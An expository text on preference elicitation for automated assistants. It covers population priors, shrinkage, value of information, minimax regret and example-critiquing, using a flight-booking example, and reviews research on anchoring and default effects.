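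The algorithm first puts each utility function in its own cluster, then repeatedly merges the two closest clusters until few enough remain. For each cluster, it picks as a prototype the member whose best strategy loses the least utility when used for the other members. It then builds a decision tree, in which each answer determines the next question, and at every step chooses the question that best separates the clusters. These are all yes-or-no questions, such as whether one outcome is better than another, or better than a gamble with a fixed probability. Chajewska and colleagues excluded gambles with probabilities too close to utility values in the database, because answers near the point of indifference are unreliable.

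The model allowed 18 strategies, but only four were best for anyone in the database. These four were the same at every age, though the number of women each one suited changed. Two of the trees needed at most six questions for a teenager and five for a 45-year-old, instead of 22 numerical assessments. For teenagers, the most important question was about having a child with Down's syndrome, which is so unlikely at that age that only an extreme view changes the recommendation. For 45-year-olds, attitudes to abortion and miscarriage mattered more.

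When Chajewska and colleagues tested the trees on women they had left out of the clustering, errors fell steadily as the database grew. Errors stayed higher for 45-year-olds, whose best strategy is more sensitive to small differences in utility. These results are encouraging, but 55 women are too few to make them conclusive. The savings also depend on the decision staying the same. If a new test became available or the risks changed, the analysts would have to recalculate the clusters, although they could reuse the same utility functions.

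### The most similar earlier user

Clustering requires complete utility functions, which few elicitors have. In *Case-Based Preference Elicitation*, Ha, Le and Haddawy suggest asking a new user a few questions, finding the earlier user whose preferences are closest, and filling the gaps with that person's preferences. Their system would choose a starting point that fits the user's first few answers, whereas the Automated Travel Assistant began with the same assumptions about everyone.

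They define the distance between two people as the probability that they rank a randomly chosen pair of options differently. Suppose one person ranks a blues club first, a movie second and basketball last, and another ranks basketball first, the blues club second and a movie last. They agree about the blues club and the movie but disagree about the other two pairs, so the distance is 2/3. This distance is the number of reversed pairs from the Mallows model, divided by the total number of pairs. For choices under risk, it is the probability that the two people rank two randomly chosen gambles differently.

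A new user has ranked only some of the options, so the system would have to average the distances over every complete ranking that fits the answers so far. With ten options and no answers, there are 3,628,800 such rankings. Ha and Haddawy (2003), in *Similarity of personal preferences*, therefore use a random sample. They start with any ranking that fits the answers, then repeatedly pick two neighboring options and toss a coin to decide whether to swap them, skipping any swap that would contradict the user's answers. After enough steps, the result is close to a random draw from all the rankings that fit.

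Their movie recommender, DIVA, works this way. Users sort some movies into those they like, find OK or dislike. DIVA finds the earlier user closest to the new one, then adopts whichever of its sampled rankings for the new user is most similar to the earlier user's ranking. Ha and Haddawy report that DIVA beat GroupLens, an established system, on both precision (the share of recommended movies that the user likes) and recall (the share of liked movies that it recommends). GroupLens measured similarity by the correlation between ratings of items both users had rated, so two people with only one rated item in common could look like perfect matches. Its developers later gave less weight to matches based on few items, which makes the comparison less impressive.

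Ha and Haddawy criticize the utility-loss distance because it is zero whenever two people have the same best option, however much they disagree about everything else. This hardly matters when a doctor has a single decision to make, but it matters for a movie recommender, which will need a second and a third choice. Their own measure has the opposite weakness, because it gives a disagreement about two movies that neither person would watch the same weight as one about their favorites. Relying on a single earlier user is also risky, since that person's oddities and mistakes become part of the starting point.

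Inconsistent answers are also a problem. Ha and Haddawy applied their measure to 38 students who had each answered 42 questions about gambles on how long they would live. Only three students gave answers that a single utility function could fit. For the rest, the researchers added answers one at a time, in random order, until no utility function could fit them all. The resulting distances were reasonable, since they matched a simple measure of attitudes to risk in 72 to 80 percent of comparisons of which of two students was more like a third.

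### Mixtures of bell curves

A density model describes how common each possible set of preferences is, so it can provide a full population prior. The simplest is a single bell curve, like the one for the value of an hour on the flight route, but it can mislead if the population has distinct groups. Suppose half the travelers are on vacation and value an hour at $25 on average, while the other half are on business and value it at $65, with a standard deviation of $5 within each group. The overall average is still $45 and the standard deviation is about $20, as in the varied population. But 42 percent of travelers would be better off with the connecting flight, compared with 23 percent under a single bell curve.

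Booking direct for everyone loses about $5.40 per booking, much the same as before, but one easy question, whether the trip is for business, now removes nearly all of the loss. An assistant that books the connection for vacationers and the direct flight for business travelers loses only about 40 cents. An elicitor that knew only the average and the standard deviation could not tell that this question would help so much.

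Chajewska and Koller fitted mixtures of this kind to the utility functions of 51 women from the same prenatal study. The groups can also differ in how they break utility down into parts. Because the data don't show which group each woman belongs to, the algorithm alternates between two steps. It first uses its current description of the groups to calculate how likely each woman is to belong to each group and to estimate what her interview left out. It then recalculates the groups' averages and variation from those results, and repeats both steps until the description stops changing.

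For both interview methods, the best models had three groups, with utility broken down differently across them. The researchers tried no more than three groups, and they acknowledge that 51 women are too few to establish the details. Their tests on simulated data show that they needed many more people. With two groups and 10 to 100 simulated people, the algorithm always found the same pair of structures, whatever the true ones were. With 1,000 to 5,000 people, it found the right structures or came very close. These simulations used 12 outcomes, compared with 22 in the interviews.

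A rough prior can still be useful. In further simulations, estimates that combined a person's noisy answers with the population model were more accurate than estimates from the answers alone. An interviewer can also use the model to spot a woman whose answers are very unusual, and check whether she misunderstood a question or has uncommon preferences.

### Hierarchical Bayes models

Companies that want to know what customers value rarely have a complete utility function for any of them. A typical survey asks each customer to make perhaps a dozen choices between products, and different customers see different products. Marketing researchers often analyze such data with a hierarchical Bayes model, which has two main levels:

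population: wᵢ ~ Normal(μ, Σ)

person: P(i chooses a over b) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(wᵢ·a − wᵢ·b))

The list wᵢ contains the weight that person i puts on each attribute, and wᵢ·a is the weighted total of option a's attributes. For flights, the weights would cover fare, hours and stops. The population level consists of the average weights, μ, and a table, Σ, of how much each weight varies and which weights vary together. Travelers who dislike stops may also dislike long trips. At the top level, the analyst chooses a vague prior for μ and Σ before seeing any data.

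The analyst estimates all of this at once, normally by drawing thousands of plausible combinations of weights, averages and variation. Everyone's choices help to determine μ and Σ, which are then used to estimate whatever a person's own choices don't settle. The estimate for a new user starts at the population level, and each answer moves it toward that individual. Chajewska and Koller use the same layers, with several groups in place of one population, but find only the single most probable description of each group because the full calculation was infeasible with incomplete data.

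The model can learn about a population from very few answers per person. Suppose an assistant asks each traveler in the varied population one question, whether to pay extra for the direct flight, and varies the price between travelers. At $60 extra, 77 percent say yes, at $90 half do, and at $130 only 16 percent do. Those shares show how willingness to pay is distributed across the population. Prices also avoid part of the problem with pooled comparisons because they measure how strongly people feel in a shared unit, although a dollar matters more to some people than to others.

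However, one answer from each traveler is not enough to distinguish differences in preferences from errors in the answers. Unless at least some travelers answer several questions, the assistant will overestimate how much preferences differ and ask more questions than it should.

The bell curve at the population level is also an assumption, and it fits a divided population badly. When each person has given only a few answers, the model pulls its estimates for both vacationers and business travelers toward an average that describes hardly anyone. Analysts can replace the bell curve with a mixture of distributions, or let the average depend on something they know about each person, such as the purpose of the trip.

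Even a rich model describes only the people who supplied the data. The women in the prenatal study came from a counseling session for women who were undecided about testing, so a prior based on them may not suit someone who decided long ago. An elicitor without any records can use a language model to guess what a new user would want, but it is then even less clear whose preferences the guess reflects.

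## Revising the starting point for one person

On the example flight route, an assistant with a population prior expects a new traveler to value an hour at $45. Suppose it asks, and she says $15. If that is right, she should take the connecting flight, because the direct one costs $60 more and saves two hours, which she values at $30. But people often answer such questions inaccurately, and few travelers value an hour at so little. The assistant has to decide how much of the gap between $45 and $15 reflects her preferences and how much is error.

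### Bayesian updating and shrinkage

Bayes' rule settles this in two steps. For each possible value of an hour, the assistant multiplies how common that value is among travelers by how likely someone with that value would be to say "$15". It then rescales the results so that they add up to 1, which gives a probability distribution for this traveler alone. If both the travelers' values and the errors in their answers follow bell curves, the mean of the new distribution is a weighted average:

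estimate = w × answer + (1 − w) × population average

w = σ² ÷ (σ² + τ²)

σ is the standard deviation of values in the population, and τ is the standard deviation of the errors. Suppose τ is $10. In the varied population, where σ is $20, w is 400/500, or 0.8, and the estimate falls from $45 to $21. That is below the $30 threshold, so the assistant books the connection. In the similar population, where σ is $5, w is 25/125, or 0.2, and the estimate falls to $39, which is still above the threshold, so the booking doesn't change.

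This pull toward the population average is called shrinkage. It weakens as answers accumulate, because averaging n answers with independent errors divides τ² by n. In the similar population, four answers of $15 bring the estimate to $30, where the two flights are equally good, so it takes a fifth such answer to change the booking.

The assistant can compare the estimate with $30 because the benefit of the direct flight, 2v − 60, is linear in v, so only the mean of v matters for the booking. Chajewska and colleagues use the same fact in their work on prenatal testing. To find the best strategy for a woman whose utilities are uncertain, they replace each unknown utility with its mean and solve the decision problem as usual.

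On average, shrinkage makes estimates more accurate. An assistant that takes answers literally has a typical error of $10 in both populations. With shrinkage, the typical error is about $8.90 in the varied population and $4.50 in the similar one.

### The cost to unusual users

Those averages hide worse estimates for people far from the middle. In the similar population, shrinkage improves estimates for travelers who value an hour at between about $33 and $57 and worsens them for everyone else, who make up about 1.4 percent of travelers if the spread really is $5. With that spread, a value of $15 an hour would be six standard deviations below the average, which is so rare that the assistant would be right to suspect a mistake.

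The assumed spread can be too small, for example if an assistant estimated it from business travelers and then began booking for students. A student who values an hour at $15 loses $30 on every direct flight, and the assistant will give too little weight to what she says about it.

Assuming too much variation is safer than assuming too little. If the true spread is $5 and the assistant assumes $20, its typical error rises from $4.50 to about $8.10, which is still better than taking answers literally. If the true spread is $20 and it assumes $5, the typical error rises from $8.90 to about $16, which is worse than using no prior at all. An elicitor should therefore widen the prior when it has little data about the population or when the new user may come from a different one.

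A wider prior makes the estimates for ordinary users a little worse. A prior with heavy tails, in which extreme values are more common than under a bell curve, worsens them less. One way to build such a prior is to mix two bell curves. Suppose the assistant assumes 95 percent of travelers come from a group with a spread of $5 and 5 percent from a group with a spread of $20, both averaging $45. The table shows its estimate after a traveler answers "$15" up to five times.

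| Number of $15 answers | Spread of $20 | Spread of $5 | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $21 | $39 | $34 |
| 2 | $18 | $35 | $22 |
| 3 | $17 | $32 | $18 |
| 4 | $17 | $30 | $17 |
| 5 | $16 | $28 | $17 |

With the mixture, the booking changes after two answers instead of five. The first answer raises the probability that the traveler belongs to the more varied group from 5 to 28 percent, and the second raises it to 76 percent. The mixture barely changes the estimate for ordinary travelers. Someone who says $40 gets an estimate of $43.92, compared with $44.00 under the single narrow curve.

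The elicitor can also check how improbable an answer is under its prior before using the answer. With a spread of $5, only about one traveler in 270 would give an answer as low as $15. The chance of five answers averaging that low is about four in a million. An assistant that keeps the narrow prior until the fifth such answer is relying on an assumption that the earlier answers have already discredited. It could instead stop and check after the first surprising answer.

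An extreme answer can come from a person with unusual preferences or from a mistake, such as giving the value of a minute instead of an hour. A heavy-tailed prior over preferences makes the first explanation more likely. If large mistakes are common, the error distribution should have heavy tails too, which reduces the weight of a single extreme answer. Asking again in different words is the best way to tell the two explanations apart, because someone who misread the first question is unlikely to misread the reworded one in the same way.

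### The value of a question

A prior also helps the elicitor choose what to ask. Chajewska and colleagues rank questions by their expected value of information, the average improvement in the decision that the answer would bring. For a yes-or-no question,

value = P(yes) × (best expected utility after yes) + P(no) × (best expected utility after no) − (best expected utility now)

A question has value only if some answer would change the decision, however uncertain the answer is. Suppose the flight assistant in the varied population can ask one of three questions, whether two hours are worth more than $60, $90 or $120 to the traveler, and travelers answer correctly. The table compares each question's value with its information gain, the average reduction in uncertainty about v, measured in bits. A yes-or-no question yields at most one bit, which it does when both answers are equally likely.

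| Are two hours worth more than… | Chance of yes | Information gain | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60 | 77% | 0.77 bits | $5.25 |
| $90 | 50% | 1 bit | $0.96 |
| $120 | 23% | 0.77 bits | $0 |

The question about $120 is worthless, even though its answer is uncertain, because the assistant would book the direct flight either way. A traveler who says yes should fly direct, and travelers who say no value an hour at about $37 on average, which is still enough to justify booking direct. The question about $60 is exactly as informative, but it captures the whole gain from knowing the traveler's preferences because the direct flight costs $60 extra. The most informative question, about $90, is worth less than a dollar.

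Information gain is a better guide when the elicitor does not yet know which decisions it will face. An assistant that will book many trips at different prices benefits from a good overall estimate of v, so it would be sensible to start with the question about $90.

Chajewska and colleagues built value of information into a complete procedure. The program begins with the population prior and finds the best strategy under it. If the expected loss from recommending that strategy is small enough, the program stops. Otherwise it asks the most valuable question, updates the distribution and finds the best strategy again. Each question is a single step of the standard gamble, such as whether the woman would prefer a guaranteed outcome to a gamble with a 70 percent chance of the best outcome. The program moves to another outcome as soon as a question about it would be more useful, even if it hasn't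 yet found the woman's point of indifference for the current one.

The program could use any percentage between 0 and 100. Chajewska and colleagues prove that, when a woman's utilities for different outcomes are unrelated, the most valuable percentage is one at which two strategies are equally good. The program therefore has only a few percentages to check, just as on the flight route it has only one value to check, $30 an hour. A woman's feelings about one outcome involving Down's syndrome are probably related to her feelings about another, and Chajewska and colleagues use an approximation for related utilities.

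They tested the program on the utility functions of 51 women who were considering prenatal tests, estimating the prior from four fifths of the women and trying the questions on the rest. With a loose limit on expected loss, the program needed an average of 2.3 to 3.9 questions, depending on the age they assumed for the mother. With a stricter limit, it needed 5.9 to 9.0. The longest interviews took 16 questions under either limit, far fewer than a full interview about the model's 108 outcomes would take.

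Under the loose limit, the average loss was between 0.01 and 0.04 on a scale from 0 (the worst outcome) to 1 (the best). But the largest loss was 0.28, which was as bad for that woman as having her chance of the best outcome rather than the worst fall by 28 percentage points. The stricter limit reduced the largest loss to 0.087. For a decision this serious, asking a few more questions seems worthwhile to protect the women whom the prior fits worst.

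The questions were also fairly easy. Over 20 questions, the percentage in the gamble averaged 21 points from the woman's point of indifference, and people answer most reliably when the percentage is far from that point. However, the replies came from recorded utilities, so the test left out the misunderstandings and fatigue of a real interview.

### Looking more than one question ahead

Choosing the most valuable next question can fail when questions are useful only in combination. *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* illustrates this with seven outcomes, six of which are arranged in a circle. Each user values two neighboring outcomes in the circle at about 0.95 and the other four at about 0.05. All six neighboring pairs are equally common favorites. The seventh outcome is a safe alternative that everyone values at about 0.75. The elicitor can choose the safe outcome or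 a 50/50 lottery between any two neighbors.

If the elicitor asks nothing, its best choice is the safe outcome, with a utility of 0.75. If it asks whether the user loves the sixth outcome and she says yes, two pairs remain possible, and betting on one of them has an expected utility of (0.95 + 0.50) ÷ 2, or 0.725. If she says no, the best bet is worth only 0.50. The safe outcome is still the best choice after either answer, so the question has no value by itself, and the same is true of every other single question. An elicitor that looks only one question ahead will therefore ask nothing and choose the safe outcome. But two or three questions would identify the user's favorite pair and raise her utility from 0.75 to 0.95, which is well worth it even after subtracting the paper's 0.02 per question.

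The paper's remedy is to treat the whole interview as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, a model for making a series of choices without seeing the true state of things. The hidden state is the user's utility function. At each step, the elicitor can either ask a question, which has a cost, or make its final recommendation, which ends the process. If P is its current distribution over the user's utilities, the value of being in that position is

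V(P) = the larger of
(a) the expected utility of the best recommendation under P
(b) the highest value, over all questions, of −cost + the average of V(P after the answer)

Because V appears on both sides, the value of a question includes the value of the questions that might follow it.

The model also allows for wrong answers. Suppose travelers in the varied population answer wrongly 3 percent of the time when the assistant asks if they would pay $60 for the direct flight. After a "no", the direct flight still has about a 10 percent chance of suiting the traveler better. A constant error rate is a simplification, since people are more likely to answer wrongly when they value the two options almost equally, but those errors also do them the least harm.

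Solving the model exactly is impractical because there are infinitely many possible utility functions and questions. In the 2002 experiments, a computer took more than three hours to compute an approximate solution for a problem with four outcomes and six possible decisions. It could then choose each question in a few hundredths of a second, but the approximation was so rough that the program often got stuck in loops or asked nonsensical questions. Looking two or three questions ahead is a compromise that takes less computation, and it would be enough for the example with seven outcomes.

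### Minimax regret

Value of information is only as reliable as the prior behind it. Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues (2006), in *Constraint-based optimization and utility elicitation using the minimax decision criterion*, propose a method that needs no prior, only limits on what the user's utilities could be. The maximum regret of an option x is the most the user could lose by getting x instead of the option that is best for her:

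MR(x) = max over u in U of [u(best option under u) − u(x)]

where U is the set of utility functions that fit her answers so far. The elicitor recommends the option with the smallest maximum regret, a rule called minimax regret.

Suppose the flight assistant knows only that a traveler values an hour at between $0 and $100. If it books the direct flight, she loses at most $60, when her time is worth nothing, but if it books the connection, she could lose up to $140, when an hour is worth $100. The assistant therefore starts with the direct flight. A simple next step is to ask about the midpoint of the remaining range. The table shows this process for a traveler who values an hour at $45.

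| Her answer | Remaining range | Maximum regret, direct | Maximum regret, connection | Booking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | $0 to $100 | $60 | $140 | Direct |
| Not above $50 | $0 to $50 | $60 | $40 | Connection |
| Above $25 | $25 to $50 | $10 | $40 | Direct |
| Above $37.50 | $37.50 to $50 | $0 | $40 | Direct |

If the assistant stopped after one question, it would book the wrong flight for an average traveler. An assistant that knew the varied population would avoid this mistake, because most travelers who value an hour below $50 are nearer the top of that range than the bottom, and their average is about $32. However, a traveler who values an hour at $15 needs only two questions, compared with five under the narrow prior. She says that an hour is worth no more than $50 and then no more than $25, after which the connection is certain to be best for her.

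Choosing questions well matters more when there are many options. Boutilier and colleagues tested several methods on a simulated car-rental problem with about 62 billion possible combinations of features. Always asking about the most uncertain utility worked poorly, because many of these questions concerned cars that nobody offers. A much better method was to ask about the most uncertain utility in either the current recommendation or the rival option that could cause the most regret. With this method, maximum regret fell from 18 percent of the best car's utility to under 2 percent after 80 questions and almost to zero after 160. In a problem about buying a house, it fell from 40 percent to under 5 percent after about 120 questions. The researchers say that 160 questions may be a lot for a typical consumer choice but are more than reasonable when the stakes are high.

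Boutilier and colleagues give two main reasons for doing without a prior. First, good priors over utility functions are hard to build and compute with, whereas limits are easier to obtain. Second, a recommendation that is good on average is "cold comfort" to someone for whom it turns out badly. They report that companies using automated elicitation for procurement wanted a guarantee about how much money they might be losing, even if they were unlikely to lose much.

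The guarantee holds only if every answer is correct, and the simulated users never made mistakes. A real traveler who values an hour at $35 might wrongly say that it is worth less than $25. The assistant would then permanently rule out her true preferences, book the connection and report a maximum regret of zero, although she has lost $10. If the assistant used a prior and a model of errors, one wrong answer would make her true preferences less probable without ruling them out.

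Minimax regret can also change its recommendation when an option is added that it would not recommend. Suppose the route gains a third flight that costs $100 less than the connection but takes ten hours longer. With v anywhere between $0 and $100, the maximum regret of the direct flight rises from $60 to $160, because a traveler whose time is worth nothing would save $160 by taking the slow flight. The maximum regret of the connection remains $140, so the assistant switches from the direct flight to the connection. It does not recommend the slow flight, which has a maximum regret of $1,040. Averaging over a prior avoids this problem because adding an option does not change the expected utilities of the others.

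A bad prior mainly hurts unusual users, and the elicitor may not notice. Minimax regret protects unusual users who answer accurately, but it burdens ordinary users with extra questions and can go badly wrong after a single mistaken answer. A prior with heavy tails seems the better choice when the elicitor has good records of similar people and answers are noisy. Minimax regret is more attractive when a careful client faces an expensive decision and no such records exist. The two can also be combined. Boutilier and colleagues suggest using a prior to choose the questions and minimax regret to make the decision, citing Wang and Boutilier's earlier paper, *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion*.

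### When to stop asking

Each method has its own stopping rule. Chajewska and colleagues stop asking questions when the expected loss from the current recommendation falls below a limit, and Boutilier and colleagues stop when the maximum regret does. In the POMDP, the elicitor stops when recommending something now is worth more than asking any further question.

These rules can disagree. After the traveler in the varied population says $15, the assistant estimates that she values an hour at $21, with a standard deviation of about $9. It would book the connection, with an expected loss of about $1.47 because she may value an hour at more than $30. If its limit on expected loss is $1, it has to ask again. But a second answer with the same error would reduce the expected loss by only about 34 cents, and a minute of her time costs about 35 cents at $21 an hour, so by that comparison it may as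 well stop. Comparing the value of the next question with its cost is usually better, as long as the elicitor looks far enough ahead, because a limit on expected loss doesn't account for how much of the loss another question could remove.

An overconfident prior harms the decision about whether to ask more questions even more than it harms the estimate itself. With a prior spread of $5, the assistant still books the direct flight after hearing "$15", and it calculates an expected loss of about 7 cents. If the traveler is telling the truth, she loses $30. Because the expected loss looks so small, the assistant doesn't ask for the five answers that would change the booking. It would not have asked even the first question, since it expected to lose less than half a cent by booking direct for everyone.

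In the prenatal tests, the program usually overestimated the remaining loss, so it tended to ask too many questions rather than too few. Other elicitors may not err in that direction. One safeguard is to ask a few users a question that seems pointless given the prior, and to compare their answers with the prior's predictions. If unexpected answers are more common than the prior predicts, the prior is too narrow and the elicitor has been stopping too soon.

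### Correcting an example

A user can react to a concrete proposal instead of answering questions. The Automated Travel Assistant, which Greg Linden, Steve Hanks and Neal Lesh described in 1997, proposed trips to a traveler. When she criticized one, for instance by asking for a later departure, the program revised its model of her preferences and proposed new trips.

Viappiani and colleagues call the technique example-critiquing and describe it as a way for people to build a model of their preferences step by step. It suits people who don't yet know what they want, because they can see what they would have to give up for a preference before committing to it. A traveler may not think to mention that she dislikes early departures until she sees one at 6 a.m.

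Boutilier (2014), in *2534 Lecture 3*, notes that a person who picks one option from a set of k has made k − 1 comparisons at once. Choosing one of five example trips therefore gives the program four comparisons, each of which rules out some utility functions. The lecture also notes that a yes-or-no question is easier to answer than a request for an exact number but narrows the range of possible values much less.

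Users also correct examples in their own words, which may not match the elicitor's attributes. In *Simultaneous Elicitation of Preference Features and Utility*, Boutilier, Regan and Viappiani give the example of a "safe" car. A parent may mean one with air bags and child restraints, while someone who drives fast may mean one with good brakes and roll bars. A population prior on how much people care about safety would mislead an elicitor that assumed they all meant the same thing. The researchers propose asking what the word means and how much it matters in the same interview, and only as far as the decision requires. If the elicitor learns that "safe" includes side air bags and that no car in the buyer's price range has them, it doesn't need to ask about the rest of the definition.

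The weight a correction should get depends on what it is about. Suppose the assistant proposes the direct flight and the traveler says she would rather save $60 and take the connection. In the varied population, if she means it, her expected value of an hour falls to about $18. In the similar population, an assistant that allowed for a 3 percent chance of error would conclude she had almost certainly misspoken. Its estimate would fall only from $45 to about $44, and it would book the direct flight against her stated wish.

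That would be absurd, even though the arithmetic is correct. She has compared the two available options, and it is her trip. The assistant could ask her to confirm, but it should then book the connection. An explicit correction should override the prior for the present decision. The prior can still help the assistant infer her preferences for other trips, because a single choice may have had a temporary cause, such as a tight budget that month.

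The assistant should give silence much less weight. In the varied population, 23 percent of travelers would be better off with the connection. If only three in ten of them object when the assistant proposes the direct flight, and nobody else does, 17 percent of those who say nothing are still on the wrong flight. An assistant that counted every uncorrected proposal as approval would grow steadily more confident that it knew the preferences of people who had merely not replied.

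## Experiments on how a starting point changes people's answers

The methods for revising a prior treat a person's answers as evidence of preferences that the elicitor did not influence. This is reasonable as long as the person doesn't see the prior. It becomes doubtful once the elicitor shows them a typical figure, a preselected option or a first proposal, because people may adjust their answers to what they see.

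### Hidden priors and visible starting points

Suppose a traveler values an hour at $15 and the flight assistant starts with an estimate of $45. If the assistant doesn't tell her this estimate, shrinkage pulls its later estimates toward $45, but her answers still center on $15, and enough of them will correct the error. Now suppose the assistant first tells her that most travelers value an hour at $45, and she moves a third of the way toward that figure. She will say about $25 however often the assistant asks, so with more answers its estimate will settle near $25 instead of $15.

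The two errors also add up. In the similar population, where values have a standard deviation of $5, an assistant with a hidden prior changes its booking after five answers of $15. If she answers $25 instead, the assistant needs thirteen answers to change it. If she moved halfway toward the displayed figure, she would answer $30, and no number of answers would change the booking.

A visible starting point can also make people's preferences look more alike than they are. If everyone in the varied population shifted their answer a third of the way toward $45, the standard deviation of the stated values would fall from $20 to about $13. An assistant that treated $13 as the true spread would estimate the benefit of learning each traveler's preference at about $1.75 a booking instead of $5.25, and would ask too few questions.

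A hidden prior still has some influence on the traveler, because the assistant uses it to choose the questions and proposals the traveler sees. Once the assistant proposes the direct flight, its private estimate works much like a default. Researchers can measure how strongly people respond to such starting points by assigning them different ones at random.

### Starting bids and anchors

Economists ran into this problem with contingent valuation, a survey method for putting a money value on things that no market trades, such as natural amenities. In a bidding game, the interviewer asks whether a respondent would pay a starting amount, then raises or lowers it until the answer changes. The starting amount should not affect the final bid of someone who knows what she would pay. *Starting Point Bias in Contingent Valuation Bidding Games* (Boyle, Bishop and Welsh, 1984) found an effect in all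 three surveys it examined. *A Note On The Existence Of Starting Point Bias In Iterative Bidding* (Samples, 1985) tested starting amounts from $1 to $8,000 in an experiment and consistently found statistically significant differences in the average final bid.

Samples describes two ways the starting amount could change people's answers. A long series of bids may frustrate respondents, so that they end the bidding game before reaching the amount they would really pay. The starting amount may also suggest to them what a reasonable bid would be. Frustration makes the recorded amount inaccurate, whereas the suggestion may change what the person is willing to pay. Larger steps between bids will frustrate people less, but the interviewer still has to name a starting amount.

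The standard gamble has the same weakness, since its result depends partly on the order of the questions. Suppose a patient's true point of indifference is 90 percent, and the elicitor works down from 99 percent one point at a time. If the patient tires and says she is undecided at 95, the elicitor records a utility of 0.95 instead of 0.90. Working up from 50 percent with an equally tired patient would produce a figure that is too low. Alternating between high and low probabilities avoids a long run in one direction, although the first probability may still influence the patient.

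Boyle and colleagues found no starting-point bias in a simulated market and suggested that only hypothetical questions might produce it, but experiments with real payments make that explanation doubtful. *Robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments* describes one from 2003, in which Dan Ariely and colleagues asked people whether they would buy ordinary products for an amount based on the last two digits of their Social Security numbers. They then asked for the most each person would pay, under rules that made an honest answer the best strategy. People with higher digits offered more, even though the digits had nothing to do with the products.

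Psychologists call this influence anchoring. *Anchoring in economics*, by Maniadis and colleagues, combines 53 studies of buying and selling prices and finds a moderate effect, smaller than early studies had reported. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* combines 2,601 results on judgments of many kinds and finds a large effect, even after correcting for publication bias, the tendency of journals to print striking results. Incentives had no discernible effect on anchoring in the price studies but seemed to weaken it in the larger collection. In both, random numbers influenced people less than other numbers did. Elicitors seldom pick a starting value at random, so their starting values may influence people more than the random numbers in these experiments did.

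In the larger collection, high and low anchors produced answers that differed by about 0.83 standard deviations on average. If travelers' answers had a standard deviation of $22, as they would in the varied population with typical errors of $10, a difference of that size would be about $18 an hour.

Some of this influence may be reasonable. A traveler who has never put a price on her time learns something when she hears that others say $45. But the assistant cannot then treat her answer as independent evidence that she resembles them.

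### The size of default effects

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 sets of results covering nearly 74,000 people. Each set compared people who had to opt in to something with people who had to opt out of it. The opt-out default increased uptake by 0.68 standard deviations on average. In studies of yes-or-no choices, the average increase was 27 percentage points.

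The 27-point figure is the gap between two opposite defaults, because the researchers left out comparisons between a default and a forced choice. If both defaults have equally strong effects, each moves about 14 percent of people away from what they would have chosen without one. The effect varied widely across the 58 results. Forty-six were positive and statistically significant, ten were not significant, and in two the default made people less likely to choose the default option. Effects were larger than average in consumer decisions and smaller in environmental ones.

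Defaults can still work well in an environmental setting. In *Default Effects and Follow-On Behavior*, Fowlie, Wolfram and colleagues ran a large randomized trial of electricity prices that varied with the time of day. Significantly more households took part when the program enrolled them automatically than when they had to sign up, even though leaving took only a phone call or a website visit.

Jachimowicz and colleagues found no sign that publication bias had inflated their average. One test suggested that studies with large effects were missing, and adding estimates for them raised the average to 0.80. But they advise caution, because such tests can mislead when results vary so much.

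Later corrections concern nudges in general, which are changes in how options are presented that leave people free to choose. A 2022 meta-analysis by Stephanie Mertens and colleagues estimated their average effect at 0.43 standard deviations. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) reduced this estimate to 0.04. For changes to the structure of a choice, which include defaults, the estimate fell from 0.58 to 0.12, or to 0.23 when Maier and colleagues used only the most precise result from each study. They considered the evidence on such changes undecided.

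Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, applied three other corrections to the same data and got average effects between −0.01 and 0.08. They still name defaults as an exception to their pessimism about nudges, but they base this exception on the meta-analysis by Jachimowicz and colleagues, so it does not independently support that meta-analysis.

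Complete records of trials avoid the problem of unpublished results. *Exploring open science practices in behavioural public policy research* describes how Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos compared nudges in academic journals with 126 trials run by two specialist nudge units, which covered 23 million people. Uptake rose by 8.7 percentage points in the journal studies and by 1.4 in the units' trials. This gap is a strong reason to discount published averages for nudges, though the figures do not separate defaults from other nudges.

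The corrected averages have critics too. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) objects that the methods behind them assume a bell curve of true effects. With an average near zero, a bell curve implies about as many negative effects as positive ones, so applying the methods suggests that researchers left many negative results unpublished. If most nudges instead do little and a few do a lot, those missing results may not exist. Even under the bell-curve assumption, the positive effects average 0.26 or 0.44, depending on the method. The research blog Data Colada argues that both the raw and corrected averages are meaningless because they combine results that aren't comparable.

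The designers of a particular booking page can't safely assume that a default will change bookings by 27 points, or that it will have no effect. To measure the effect, they would have to show different defaults to randomly chosen travelers and compare their bookings.

### Effort, endorsement and reference dependence

Whether a default distorts preferences depends on why people keep it. If they keep it because changing it is a nuisance, their preferences may be intact, and an easier form would reveal them. If they take it as advice, it has changed what they believe about the options. It may also become their reference point, which changes how they evaluate the options.

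Dinner, Johnson and colleagues (2011), in *Partitioning Default Effects*, tried to separate these causes in three experiments. Participants imagined that a contractor had remodeled their home and fitted 18 light bulbs. For some participants these were incandescent bulbs, which cost $9 in total but used a lot of electricity, and for others they were efficient compact fluorescent bulbs, which cost $54 in total. The contractor offered to switch to the other kind without charging for labor.

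In the first experiment, with 190 people, 44 percent chose incandescent bulbs when these were already in place, compared with 20 percent when fluorescent bulbs were. Participants also rated how much they had based their choice on what was easier, what the contractor seemed to want, or what most people would do. None of these ratings predicted who kept the default.

Dinner and colleagues drew on query theory, which holds that people judge options by recalling reasons for one side at a time, and that the reasons they recall first make it harder to recall reasons for the other side. When participants listed their thoughts before choosing, they tended to list more advantages of the installed bulbs and to list them earlier. These differences statistically accounted for the default effect.

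In a second experiment, the researchers timed the decision. The slower half of participants kept the default 62 percent of the time and the faster half 57 percent, so those who kept it do not seem to have been saving mental effort. In the third experiment, the researchers set the order in which participants listed reasons for each option. The default shifted choices by 39 percentage points when participants listed reasons for it first, but by only 7 points, which was not statistically significant, when they started with the alternative.

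This is good evidence that the order of thoughts matters, but it does not show that reversing the order eliminates default effects. The third experiment had only 126 participants in four groups, so if the groups were about equal in size, the margin of error around the 7 points is roughly 25 points either way. The scenario also made switching so easy that effort had little chance to matter, and people who took the default as advice may not have realized it. Peer Community in Registered Reports' *Understanding the impact of status quo bias and the default effect* (2023) approved a plan by Mei Yam and Gilad Feldman to repeat the work, and a reviewer noted that nobody had yet replicated it.

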